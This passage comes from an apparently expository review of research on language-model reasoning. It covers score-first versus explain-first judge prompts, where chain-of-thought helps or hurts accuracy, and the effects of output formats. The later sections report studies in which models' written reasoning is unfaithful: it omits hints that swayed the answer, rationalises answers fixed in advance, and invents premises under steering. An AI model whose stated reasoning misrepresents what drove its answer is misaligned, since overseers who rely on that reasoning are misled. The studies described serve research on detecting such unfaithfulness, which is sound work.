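Chiang and Lee varied the sampling temperature and added instructions to the start of the prompt, such as telling ChatGPT to act like a human annotator. The correlations for score-then-explain held up in almost all of these variations, while those for a "score only" prompt with added evaluation steps fell. Chiang and Lee found that neither giving the score first nor giving the explanation first was significantly better overall. Their evidence comes from one model, long since replaced, and two kinds of text.

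Later studies disagree about whether a judge should reason first. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges normally wrote a detailed explanation before their verdict. When the prompt told them to give only the verdict, consistency worsened widely, on both the easy and hard parts of the test. The study compares reasoning first with no reasoning, so it doesn't separate the effect of asking for an explanation from the effect of writing one first. It also doesn't test a verdict followed by an explanation.

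Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, found that a model's ratings agreed better with their own when it gave the score before the explanation. The model, an open one with 32 billion parameters, rated short texts from 0 to 2 for qualities such as fluency. The instructions they had borrowed asked for the explanation first. Reversing the order also cut each judgement from about 150 tokens to 10, which was itself a reason to switch, since they had hundreds of thousands of texts to rate.

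They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.62 for fluency and 0.78 for whether a text was about the requested concept, but they report it only for the score-first order, so the size of the improvement is unknown. They also made the explanation optional in the new prompt, writing that the judge "may" describe its reasons after the rating. This request is weaker than Chiang and Lee's, and without a "score only" condition it is impossible to tell whether it had any effect.

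*FeedEval* (2026) reports a similar result for essay grading. Two open 8-billion-parameter models graded essays less accurately when trained to write feedback before the score than when trained to give the score first. The models were fine-tuned, so the result does not apply directly to changing the prompt.

The kind of judgement may explain much of the disagreement. To decide which of two answers to a question is better, a judge may have to work out the question itself, and reasoning first helps it do that. Rating fluency is closer to recording an impression, so 150 tokens of discussion are more likely to lead to a different score than to reveal anything new. None of these studies varied only the kind of judgement, so this is a guess.

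A judge model that has to give its verdict first does not always do so, which can distort the results. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examines software that infers a judge's preference between two responses from its first-token probabilities instead of its full reply. Three Qwen3 judges began with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. In these cases, the software mostly picked whichever response was listed first. Swapping the two responses changed the first-token verdict on 89.7% of these pairs, compared with 47.5% when the judge could finish its reply.

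Accuracy moved by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so it hardly revealed the problem. Evaluators who use a score-first prompt should therefore check how often the reply starts with the score, as Sin and colleagues did for their open models.

### Why the request might help

Chiang and Lee suggest that a model which has to explain its rating tends to choose one that is easy to explain. Ratings close to the human ones are easier to explain, so agreement with people improves. The idea extends to questions with right answers, since a correct answer is usually easier to justify than a wrong one. But the model can favour the answer it can justify only if it has some information about the justification before writing it.

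Sin and colleagues propose how this could happen. They cite a 2024 paper by Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine for the claim that while a model computes one token, it may also compute information useful for later tokens. If the prompt demands a justification, the model may do some of the work for it while still producing the answer, and that work can improve the answer. This proposal is compatible with the first, because it describes the computation that makes the answers described there more likely.

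A model cannot do a long calculation in this way, because a transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers and a four-word request adds only a few tokens to the prompt. This would explain why the request helps so little on GSM8K, where most problems take several steps of arithmetic.

The competition problems do not fit this account well, because they need at least as many steps as GSM8K problems but showed larger gains. Sin and colleagues attribute the small gain on GSM8K to strong direct answers that left little room for improvement, but their figures do not support this. The models started at an average of 33% on GSM8K and gained 0.2 points, while on BIG-Bench Hard they started at 60% and gained 1.8 points. Old competition problems and their solutions are easy to find online, so the request may help models recall answers seen in training, rather than work ahead. The experiments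 do not test this possibility.

A more sceptical explanation is that any change of wording shifts some answers, and this one happened to improve them. Asking for a summary shifted scores by −1.1, +1.9 and −0.5 points on the three benchmarks, which gives an idea of how large such shifts can be. The gains from asking for a justification were about twice that size, at 2.2, 3.7 and 1.0 points. But random shifts would not improve the scores of all 13 models, so at least part of the effect must be systematic.

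The request could still change the answer systematically without the model preparing a justification. In the text that models learn from, people who give reasons for an answer have probably taken more care over it than people who give the answer alone. The words "justify your answer" may therefore make the model imitate the more careful writers. The ablation cannot rule this out, because a request for a summary suggests less care than a request for reasons.

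Another possible explanation is the harm done by asking for the "score only", which probably accounts for much of what Chiang and Lee saw. It explains the results on questions with right answers much less well, because a request for a summary also lets the model write more than a bare answer, yet on average it brought almost no gain.

Asking for an immediate answer "as a careful examiner would give it", with nothing to write afterwards, would be one way to test whether the gain in accuracy comes from imitating a careful writer or from working out the justification in advance. If accuracy rose as much as it does with a request for reasons, the expected justification would contribute little to the gain.

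## How much reasoning before the answer changes it

Asking a model to justify its answer afterwards usually changes accuracy by a couple of percentage points. Reasoning written before the answer can raise accuracy by sixty points on arithmetic, make almost no difference on factual questions, and lower accuracy by more than twenty points on some pattern-recognition tasks.

### Why written steps help

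One of the example problems in Wei and colleagues asks how many keystrokes it takes to type the numbers from 1 to 500. A written solution could go like this:

1. The numbers 1 to 9 have one digit each, so they take 9 × 1 = 9 keystrokes.
2. There are 90 numbers from 10 to 99, and they take 90 × 2 = 180.
3. There are 401 numbers from 100 to 500, and they take 401 × 3 = 1,203.
4. The total is 9 + 180 + 1,203 = 1,392.

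A model that answers directly has to do all of this in a fixed number of layers before it writes the answer. If it writes out the steps, it only has to do one small calculation at a time. Once "401" is in the text, the model can read it when it multiplies by 3, and by the last line it only has to add three numbers it has already written. Mistakes carry forward in the same way. A model that counted 400 three-digit numbers instead of 401 could do everything else correctly and still end up with 1,389.

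In the best-known early result, the 540-billion-weight version of Google's PaLM solved 17.9% of GSM8K problems when answering directly and 56.9% when Wei and colleagues showed it eight worked examples. The gains were very small or negative on problems that took a single step, as one would expect if the benefit comes from intermediate results. Models well below 100 billion weights did not benefit, because they wrote fluent but illogical steps.

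Longer replies also give a model more computation, which alone might have explained the gain. Wei and colleagues tested this by having models write a row of dots before the answer, one for each character of the equation needed to solve the problem. Accuracy was about the same as with direct answering.

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested which features of the worked examples matter. Their model, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, solved 15.4% of 800 GSM8K problems when answering directly and 48.5% with ordinary worked examples. When they replaced the reasoning in the examples with nonsense that still used the numbers from the question, accuracy fell only to 39.5%. When the model got a new problem right, its own steps were almost always valid, so it had not copied the nonsense.

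Shuffling the parts of the examples lowered accuracy much more, to 23.1%. This fits the keystroke problem, where the 401 is useful only if it appears before the multiplication that uses it.

### Which tasks gain

Much of the early evidence came from arithmetic. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, looked at a much wider range of tasks. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering, spread across 110 papers.

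| Type of task | Average gain from reasoning first (points) |
|---|---|
| Symbolic and algorithmic, such as sorting words | 14.2 |
| Mathematics | 12.3 |
| Logic | 6.9 |
| Everything else | 0.7 |

Published results may favour methods that worked, but Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems, but by little or nothing on commonsense questions and reading comprehension.

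MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, contains both kinds of question. Sprague and colleagues sorted its questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's reply. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain, and the two protocols were almost equally accurate on the rest. The test is crude, and an evaluator can't always apply it in advance because the sign may appear only in the reply. But it shows that an average over a mixed exam can mislead, since a three-point gain on MMLU may come from a large gain on the calculations and none on the history questions.

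Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution to find out which part of the work benefits. In the keystroke problem, the plan is the expression 9 × 1 + 90 × 2 + 401 × 3, and execution is calculating its value. They had models write the plan as a short program, then either answer straight from the plan or carry it out step by step. Most of the gain, especially in mathematics, came from writing out the execution rather than from having a plan. Running the program on a computer usually gave better results than either method.

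### Results from newer models

In 2026, chain-of-thought prompting still helped much more with calculation than with other tasks. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports average gains across three models of 60.6 points on GSM8K and 60.5 on MATH, but only 3.2 on MMLU and 1.4 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. On HumanEval, which tests writing short programs, one model lost 28.7 points, another gained 9.1 and the third gained 23.2.

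Some gains also depend on how capable the model is. *WearableQA* (2026) tests questions about data from devices such as fitness trackers. Claude Opus 4.6 gained up to 27 points from reasoning first on questions involving one kind of signal, while open models gained an average of 2.3 points. Reasoning first also reduced models' bias toward certain letters among the ten answer options. A small Llama model chose the same letter 51% of the time when answering directly, but spread its choices almost evenly when it reasoned first.

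A small gain from chain-of-thought prompting can understate how much reasoning helps, because the "direct" answers may already contain some reasoning. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open models to show no working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. The researchers therefore added a stricter condition, in which they began the answer for the model and cut it off after a few words.

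Chain-of-thought prompting improved the most accurate of their 36 models by 2.7 points over the answers it gave on request, but by 16.0 points over the answers it was forced to give. In about one in five pairs of models, changing the baseline changed which model gained more. However, as with interrupted reasoning models, forcing an answer may make the gain look too large.

Models have also improved much faster with written reasoning than without it. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a person would need for the tasks that a model can do without writing any reasoning. That time doubles about once a year, while earlier work found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks with reasoning allowed. The tasks differ, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but Redwood Research attributes most of the capability gains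 since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

A model may be able to produce these answers with little written reasoning. Over 25 tasks, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured average accuracies of 46% for direct answering and 69% for chain-of-thought prompting with Llama 3.1 8B. They then adjusted the model's internal state once, just before it began to answer, and reached 85% with about a tenth of the text. However, they built each adjustment from internal states sorted by whether they led to the correct answer, so a user who doesn't know the answer could not make the same adjustment.

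### Swapping the order

Some experiments ask for reasons in both conditions and change only whether the reasons come before or after the answer. This comes closer to measuring the effect of the reasoning text alone than a comparison with direct answering does.

*Order Matters in Hallucination* begins with a question that many models got wrong in 2024, whether 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Claude answered correctly when the prompt didn't specify whether to answer or explain first, but incorrectly when it had to answer first. The main experiment compared answering first with explaining first on four multiple-choice datasets. The table shows results for two of the four models. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, LogiQA tests logic, and the BIG-bench task is to pick the funny edit of a film title or band name.

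| Model and dataset | Answer first (% right) | Reasoning first (% right) | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MMLU | 83.8 | 86.0 | 11.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, LogiQA | 72.5 | 72.4 | 13.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, TruthfulQA | 83.4 | 82.6 | 10.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BIG-bench | 88.8 | 88.8 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MMLU | 76.4 | 82.1 | 18.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, LogiQA | 68.0 | 65.5 | 24.1 |
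| Llama 3.1 70B, TruthfulQA | 69.0 | 65.6 | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BIG-bench | 82.3 | 85.9 | 11.2 |

On the humour task, Claude was equally accurate whether it reasoned before or after answering, yet about one answer in ten changed. Across all four models, the share of answers that changed ranged from 9.8% to 34.2%. Some of these changes are probably noise, which the procedure cannot measure because it queries each prompt only once.

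Two questions from TruthfulQA show that reasoning first can change a wrong answer to a right one, or the reverse. Asked whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize, Claude first said no, then mentioned the Nigerian laureate Wole Soyinka and argued that the prize was his and not the country's. When it reasoned first, it mentioned Soyinka before answering and said yes, which the dataset counts as correct. Asked when to watch out for vampires, Claude immediately answered that vampires aren't real, but when it reasoned first, it went through vampire folklore and chose a wrong option.

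*Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) made an even smaller change. Its models answered questions about pictures in JSON, a format made up of labelled fields. Both conditions used the same instructions and fields, and only the order of the answer and the explanation differed.

In one task, models had to decide whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. For contradictions, a Qwen model scored 79.2, on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, when it gave the explanation first, and 52.1 when it gave the answer first. The flip rate was 41.9%. An older model, LLaVA, scored lower on the same cases with the explanation first (62.4) than with the answer first (75.6).

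On Winoground, where the model matches captions to pictures, Qwen's average accuracy was almost the same with the explanation first (63.5%) as with the answer first (62.5%). Changing the order changed about three answers in ten, but it seems mainly to have affected which picture Qwen tended to pick. When the first of two pictures was the right match, accuracy was 71.5% with the explanation first and 42.5% with the answer first. When the second picture was right, the figures were 55.5% and 82.5%.

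### When the output format leaves no room to reason

Programs that use a model's output often require JSON, and the order of the fields can determine whether the model reasons before or after it answers. If the answer field comes before the reasoning field, the model has to justify an answer it has already given, even if the developer wanted a chain of thought. A format without a reasoning field may leave no room for reasoning.

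Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested several arrangements with GPT-4o-mini on 100 hard competition problems.

| Required output | Accuracy (%) | Median length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Free text with reasoning | 60 | 752 |
| Any valid JSON | 51 | 436 |
| JSON following a detailed template | 34 | 852 |
| A forced function call | 10 | 328 |

In a function call, the model passes its answer to another program as a set of values. The model wrote no reasoning before the values when the call was required. When the call was optional, the model used it on only 8 of the 100 problems and solved 57.

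Accuracy still fell by 26 points with the detailed template, which asked for a step-by-step solution as well as a final answer, so field order is not the only issue. Fan argues that reasoning and formatting compete for the model's limited capacity. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini recovered 80% and 87% of the lost accuracy, respectively, when they reasoned freely and converted the result to JSON afterwards.

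Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, reached a similar conclusion about six open models. Most of the loss in accuracy appeared as soon as the prompt asked for a format, even without software that blocks every token that would break it. Many researchers had blamed this blocking for the loss. About 24% of the answers that were right in free text became wrong. Average accuracy fell by only about four points, so many wrong answers must have become right.

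Fan found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 36.2 points with the detailed template, while Lee and colleagues found no loss in any of their formats. Fan's explanation, which largely resolves the disagreement, is that the template made Haiku's replies so long that many hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Stronger models lost little in Fan's tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was as accurate in JSON as in free text, and Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on a difficult competition, a difference of seven answers out of 133.

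### Where reasoning first lowers accuracy

People do worse at several tasks when they put their thoughts into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) gave models six such tasks and found that the models did clearly worse on three when they reasoned before answering.

One of the three involved artificial grammars, hidden rules for generating strings of letters. The model saw 15 strings from a grammar and had to judge whether a new string followed the same grammar. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Most other models lost between 2 and 9 points, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not lose any. The paper's most quoted figure, a drop of 36.3 points, compares OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview with GPT-4o answering directly. Because these are different models, the reasoning may not account for all of the gap.

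In the face recognition task, GPT-4o had to pick out a person it had already seen from five pictures, and its accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2% when it reasoned before answering. All five faces fitted the same description of age, eye colour, hair and other features, so describing them in those terms could not help the model tell them apart.

In the remaining task where reasoning clearly hurt performance, the model had to learn which of two groups each of ten vehicles belonged to, with feedback after every guess. One feature predicted the group 80% of the time, while each vehicle's unique colour identified it with certainty. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list when answering directly and 12.5 when reasoning first. With reasoning, it got stuck at about eight correct out of ten, the score it would get by following the 80% rule and ignoring the exceptions.

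On the other three tasks, Liu and colleagues found no consistent harm. GPT-4o improved from 53.2% to 93.9% at spotting contradictions in one set of sentences, although people get worse at this after trying to explain how both statements could be true. Harm to people's performance therefore helps predict harm to a model's only when the cause applies to both. The researchers chose all six tasks because they seemed likely to cause trouble, so the results are weak evidence of how common such losses are.

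Chain-of-thought prompting can also lower accuracy when a model has to infer a rule from examples. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on nine datasets of this kind and found that direct answering beat chain-of-thought by an average of 5.1 points. They suspected that the reasoning put too much text between the examples and the answer. To test this, they had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the filler grew longer.

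On two datasets, real reasoning did even worse than the filler, so distance was not the whole explanation. The models were also bad at stating the rule. On one dataset, they found the rule and applied it correctly in only 5.3% of cases, yet 16.7% of their answers after reasoning were right, so some correct answers must have followed a wrong rule.

The broadest evidence that reasoning first can hurt performance comes from medicine. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, compared the two protocols on 87 tasks based on real clinical text, such as extracting diagnoses from patient records. Of 95 models, 82 did worse when they reasoned first. Strong models lost little (3.5 points for GPT-4o and 1.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash), and weak ones lost more.

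Longer reasoning was associated with larger losses in performance. Performance on the same questions declined much less with direct answers, so the pattern probably isn't just a result of harder records requiring longer reasoning. Wu and colleagues also found smaller losses when the reasoning covered more of the medical terms in the record, which suggests that the losses come partly from reasoning that drifts away from the source text.

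Other studies find that more reasoning can be worse than less. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that models did best with a moderate amount of reasoning on questions about what other people believe or intend, and that limiting how long they reasoned reduced the failures. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped on questions about social intent but hurt on some physics and wording puzzles where the model's first answer had been right. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) found that reasoning before answering made little difference or lowered accuracy on tasks that mostly require looking at a picture.

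Reasoning first can change a model's score by affecting the format of its answers, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) found that seven of nine models lost between 8.8 and 37.2 points on a multiple-choice test about court decisions when they reasoned first. The proposed cause is that they stopped following the answer format while reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 19.2 points on the same test. On a different test about contracts, Nemotron gained 43.8 points from reasoning first, mainly because the scoring software could not read many of its direct answers. Evaluators should count unreadable replies separately before concluding that reasoning changed a model's answers.

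### Where to expect a different answer

Most of these studies report accuracy but no flip rate. Two accuracies still put limits on it. Let $p$ be the share of right answers under direct answering and $q$ the share under chain-of-thought prompting, on questions with one right answer each. Then

$$|q - p| \;\le\; \text{flip rate} \;\le\; (1 - p) + (1 - q)$$

The lower limit holds because accuracy can't change unless some answers change. The upper limit holds because two different answers can't both be right, so every flip involves at least one wrong answer. The table applies both limits to a 7-billion-weight Qwen model from *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* and to GPT-4o on two of the tasks from Liu and colleagues.

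| Task | Direct answering (%) | Reasoning first (%) | Lowest possible flip rate (%) | Highest possible flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 23.1 | 91.1 | 68.0 | 85.8 |
| Competition problems (MATH) | 16.8 | 84.3 | 67.5 | 98.9 |
| Broad exam (MMLU) | 74.1 | 78.7 | 4.6 | 47.2 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 90.5 | 90.5 | 0 | 19.0 |
| Artificial grammars | 87.5 | 64.4 | 23.1 | 48.1 |
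| Face recognition | 64.0 | 51.2 | 12.8 | 84.8 |

For calculations with several steps, reasoning first usually changes the answer, unless the model can already solve the problem directly. The new answer is usually better.

On questions that mainly test knowledge or common sense, most answers stay the same when the model reasons first. The flip rates in *Order Matters in Hallucination* suggest that between a tenth and a quarter may change, with roughly as many becoming right as becoming wrong. A user who gets two different answers to such a question therefore has little reason to trust the one that followed reasoning more than the other.

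When the task is to match a pattern, recognise a face or extract facts from a messy record, a changed answer is more likely to be worse. Most of the evidence comes from models of 2024 and 2025, and the size of the loss varied greatly between them. Stronger models tended to lose less on clinical text, but GPT-4o had the largest loss on artificial grammars, so a stronger model can still do worse.

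## When reasoning written first is itself a rationalisation

On questions of knowledge and common sense, models usually give the same answer whether or not they reason first. The reasoning may then be a post-hoc rationalisation, even though the model writes it before the answer.

A rationalisation can look exactly like a derivation, so reading the reasoning is not enough to tell which it is. Researchers have therefore altered the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, planted hints to see whether they appear in the reasoning, and searched models' internal states for an answer that is already present before the reasoning begins.

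### Tampering with the reasoning

The best-known early tests are those that Lanham and colleagues ran in 2023 on a 175-billion-weight Anthropic chat model, using eight multiple-choice tasks. They collected 100 chains of thought per question, with an average length of four sentences, and altered them in four ways:

1. They cut the chain off after each sentence in turn, starting with no sentences at all, and asked for an answer at each point.
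2. They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, let the original model continue from there, and then asked for the answer.
3. They replaced the chain with rows of dots.
4. They had a model reword the chain without seeing the question.

On one question, the model was clearly using the written reasoning, because a mistake planted there changed its answer. In the question's imaginary population, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model's original chain multiplied the two figures and reached the correct answer, 7.2%. When the altered chain gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

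The last two columns of the table show roughly how often the answer changed when Lanham and colleagues cut the chain of thought short or inserted a mistake into it, averaged over the places where they did so.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Changed by cutting (%) | Changed by a mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 44 | 52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 26 | 31 |
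| MMLU (broad exam) | 68 | 71 | 12 | 21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71 | 66 | 12 | 23 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59 | 63 | 11 | 20 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82 | 84 | 7 | 15 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 88 | 90 | 5 | 11 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 2 | 7 |

Answers given after the complete chain of thought differed from those given without one more than 60% of the time on algebra, but less than 10% of the time on the three school-science sets. On LogiQA, reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point. Such a small gain therefore does not prove that the reasoning was a rationalisation.

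Dots did not improve accuracy, as in the earlier test by Wei and colleagues. Rewording the chain hardly changed accuracy either, so the benefit did not come from information hidden in its exact wording.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-weight model more often than those of the 175-billion-weight one. They concluded that larger models reason less faithfully on most of these tasks, but a larger model may need less written reasoning to reach the same answer.

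### Planting a hint

Another test uses a hint to influence the model's answer, so the experimenter knows one reason for it. The experimenter asks a question with and without the hint, keeps the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. In an influential 2023 version, Miles Turpin and others used worked examples that pushed the model towards a particular answer. According to Lanham and colleagues, the model's answers shifted in that direction, but its reasoning gave other grounds and did not mention the examples' influence.

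Reasoning models have the same weakness. Cox and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and others, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, in which fewer than 20% of samples mentioned that the model had used a hint.

A chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint may still have influenced the answer. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) planted hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, and measured the probability of the model's final answer after each reasoning step. If the hint alone had determined the answer, that probability should have been high from the start.

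In two small models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, the probability of the answer rose during the reasoning, even though the reasoning never acknowledged the hint. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the probability was high throughout, even when the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Whether the reasoning influences the answer is therefore a separate question from whether it accurately reports what caused it.

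Models can also rationalise without a planted hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions with opposite correct answers, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A.

When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 replies. One reply gave the reason that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200 replies, in one case on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each chain of reasoning looks acceptable alone, but together they suggest that the model was already biased towards "no" and produced reasoning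 to fit.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as showing rationalisation only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched its general leaning on questions of that type. The rate was 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. The low figures are encouraging, but the measure misses other failures, such as when a model settles on the right answer in advance and then defends it.

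Arcuschin and colleagues also caution that the wording of a question may affect which facts a model recalls. The model could then reason from those facts to its answer, and the result would still look like rationalisation.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Cox and colleagues looked for the answer inside the model. They used five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights and four yes-or-no tasks:

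- whether a sentence contains an anachronism
- whether a statement follows from a description of how objects are ordered (logical deduction)
- whether an action is socially acceptable
- whether a sentence about sport is plausible

As a model reads, it represents the text as lists of numbers called activations. Cox and colleagues recorded the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the model started reasoning. They averaged these activations over training questions that the model went on to answer yes, did the same for questions it answered no, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of activations. A probe built from it scores a new question by how closely the model's activations point in that direction.

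They rated each probe by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question that the model will answer with yes than to a randomly chosen question that it will answer with no. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1.

| Task | Lowest AUC of the five models | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 | 1.000 |
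| Social acceptability | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Sport | 0.808 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 |

On the first two tasks, the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly before the model wrote any reasoning. It did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning before answering generally improved accuracy most. That would be expected if the models worked out those answers while reasoning.

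A probe may be able to predict an answer before the model has reached it, though. Cox and colleagues translated the probe directions into words and found general concepts such as "impossible" for anachronisms. A model that reads about someone using an iPhone at Iwo Jima may register that something is impossible. That is enough for a probe to predict the answer, but the model may still need to connect it with the question.

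They also replaced the reasoning with dots and asked for the answer, using 50 questions for each model and task, all of which the model had answered correctly. In 18 of the 20 model-task combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. The two exceptions were on the sport task, where 52% of Gemma 2 9B's answers and 32% of Qwen 2.5 1.5B's answers changed.

On the logic task, dots changed none of Qwen 2.5 3B's 50 answers, although the probe's AUC was only 0.690. Either the model already had an answer that the probe could not detect, or it worked one out at the last moment. The prompt still contained four worked examples with reasoning, which probably made it easier to answer without a new chain of thought.

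### A wrong chain can override an early answer

In another test, Cox and colleagues had GPT-5 edit each model's correct reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The edits were small, such as a negation or a swapped word. The table shows how often the answer changed, as a range across the five models.

| Task | Changed by dots (%) | Changed by a wrong chain (%) |
|---|---|---|
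| Anachronisms | 2–14 | 52–78 |
| Social acceptability | 0–2 | 10–38 |
| Sport | 10–52 | 16–54 |
| Logical deduction | 0–20 | 18–40 |

On anachronisms, the models hardly needed the reasoning, yet most of their answers changed when their supposed reasoning supported the opposite answer. An early answer can therefore be tentative, even when the model would have given it without any reasoning.

Cox and colleagues also changed the early answer directly, by a method called steering. While the model wrote, they kept adding a multiple of the probe direction to its activations, to push it from a correct yes to no or from a correct no to yes. As a control, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to the probe direction. Pushing along the probe direction flipped more answers than the random pushes did in every combination of model and task. The share of answers flipped by random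 pushes levelled off at about 50%, as expected if the model was reduced to guessing.

Some of the steered models produced false claims that supported the new answer. One had judged a sentence about Lionel Messi correctly, but after steering it called him a basketball player and gave the opposite answer. Others stated the facts correctly but gave answers that contradicted them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

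These examples look like rationalisation, but many of the steered chains did not support their conclusions. In a random sample of 200, a model judge found 47 that supported the conclusion with invented premises, 40 whose premises were true but did not support it, and 108 whose premises were false and did not support it either. Cox and colleagues also steered the model at every token, including those of the final answer, so the steering may have changed some answers directly rather than through an early belief.

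### How a first leaning shapes the reasoning

Between a fixed answer and an open mind, there is room for bias. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, borrow the idea of confirmation bias from psychology, where it means seeking out and reading evidence in ways that support what one already believes. They treat a model's probabilities under direct answering as its prior belief $B$. In the notation used earlier,

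$$p(c, y \mid x, B) = p(c \mid x, B)\; p(y \mid x, c, B)$$

The belief can affect both which reasons the model writes and how much those reasons influence its answer.

Wan and colleagues found signs in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights that a model's confidence in an answer affects both the reasoning it writes and how much its final answer depends on that reasoning. When Mistral-7B was confident about a common-sense question, it wrote shorter chains, with more support for one option and less explanation of why the others were wrong. The chains also tended to support the answer it would have given directly. When it was less confident, its final answer depended more on the quality of the reasoning.

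To separate the two effects, researchers gave one model reasoning written by another. They chose cases where the reasoning was enough to answer the question but supported a different option from the one the reading model preferred. The table shows how often the reading model followed the reasoning.

| Questions | Reading model | Strong prior belief (%) | Weak prior belief (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | OLMo2-7B | 50 | 78 |
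| Common sense | Mistral-7B | 51 | 83 |
| Social situations | OLMo2-7B | 42 | 57 |
| Social situations | Mistral-7B | 38 | 70 |

Even models with strong beliefs followed the contrary reasoning about 40% to 50% of the time. As in the wrong-chain test, an early leaning makes a change of answer less likely but does not rule it out. When a model writes its own reasoning, the leaning also makes it less likely to produce the contrary argument.

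### Large reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models to reach correct answers through long chains of reasoning, so the results from small chat models may not apply to them. When Cox and colleagues repeated their tests on GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model, the probe did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms. Steering flipped barely more answers than random steering did, even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was above 0.9. Cox and colleagues suspect such a model relies more on its written reasoning.

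In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion weights and GPT-OSS 120B. At many points in the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways: using a probe on the model's activations, prompting the model to answer immediately, and having a second model read the reasoning so far and report whether it had reached an answer. If the probe can predict the answer long before the second model can, the written reasoning does not show how far the first model has got.

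The gap was large on MMLU, which mostly tests recall. In 215 of 522 replies by DeepSeek-R1, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. When asked what "New World Order" had meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction did not change.

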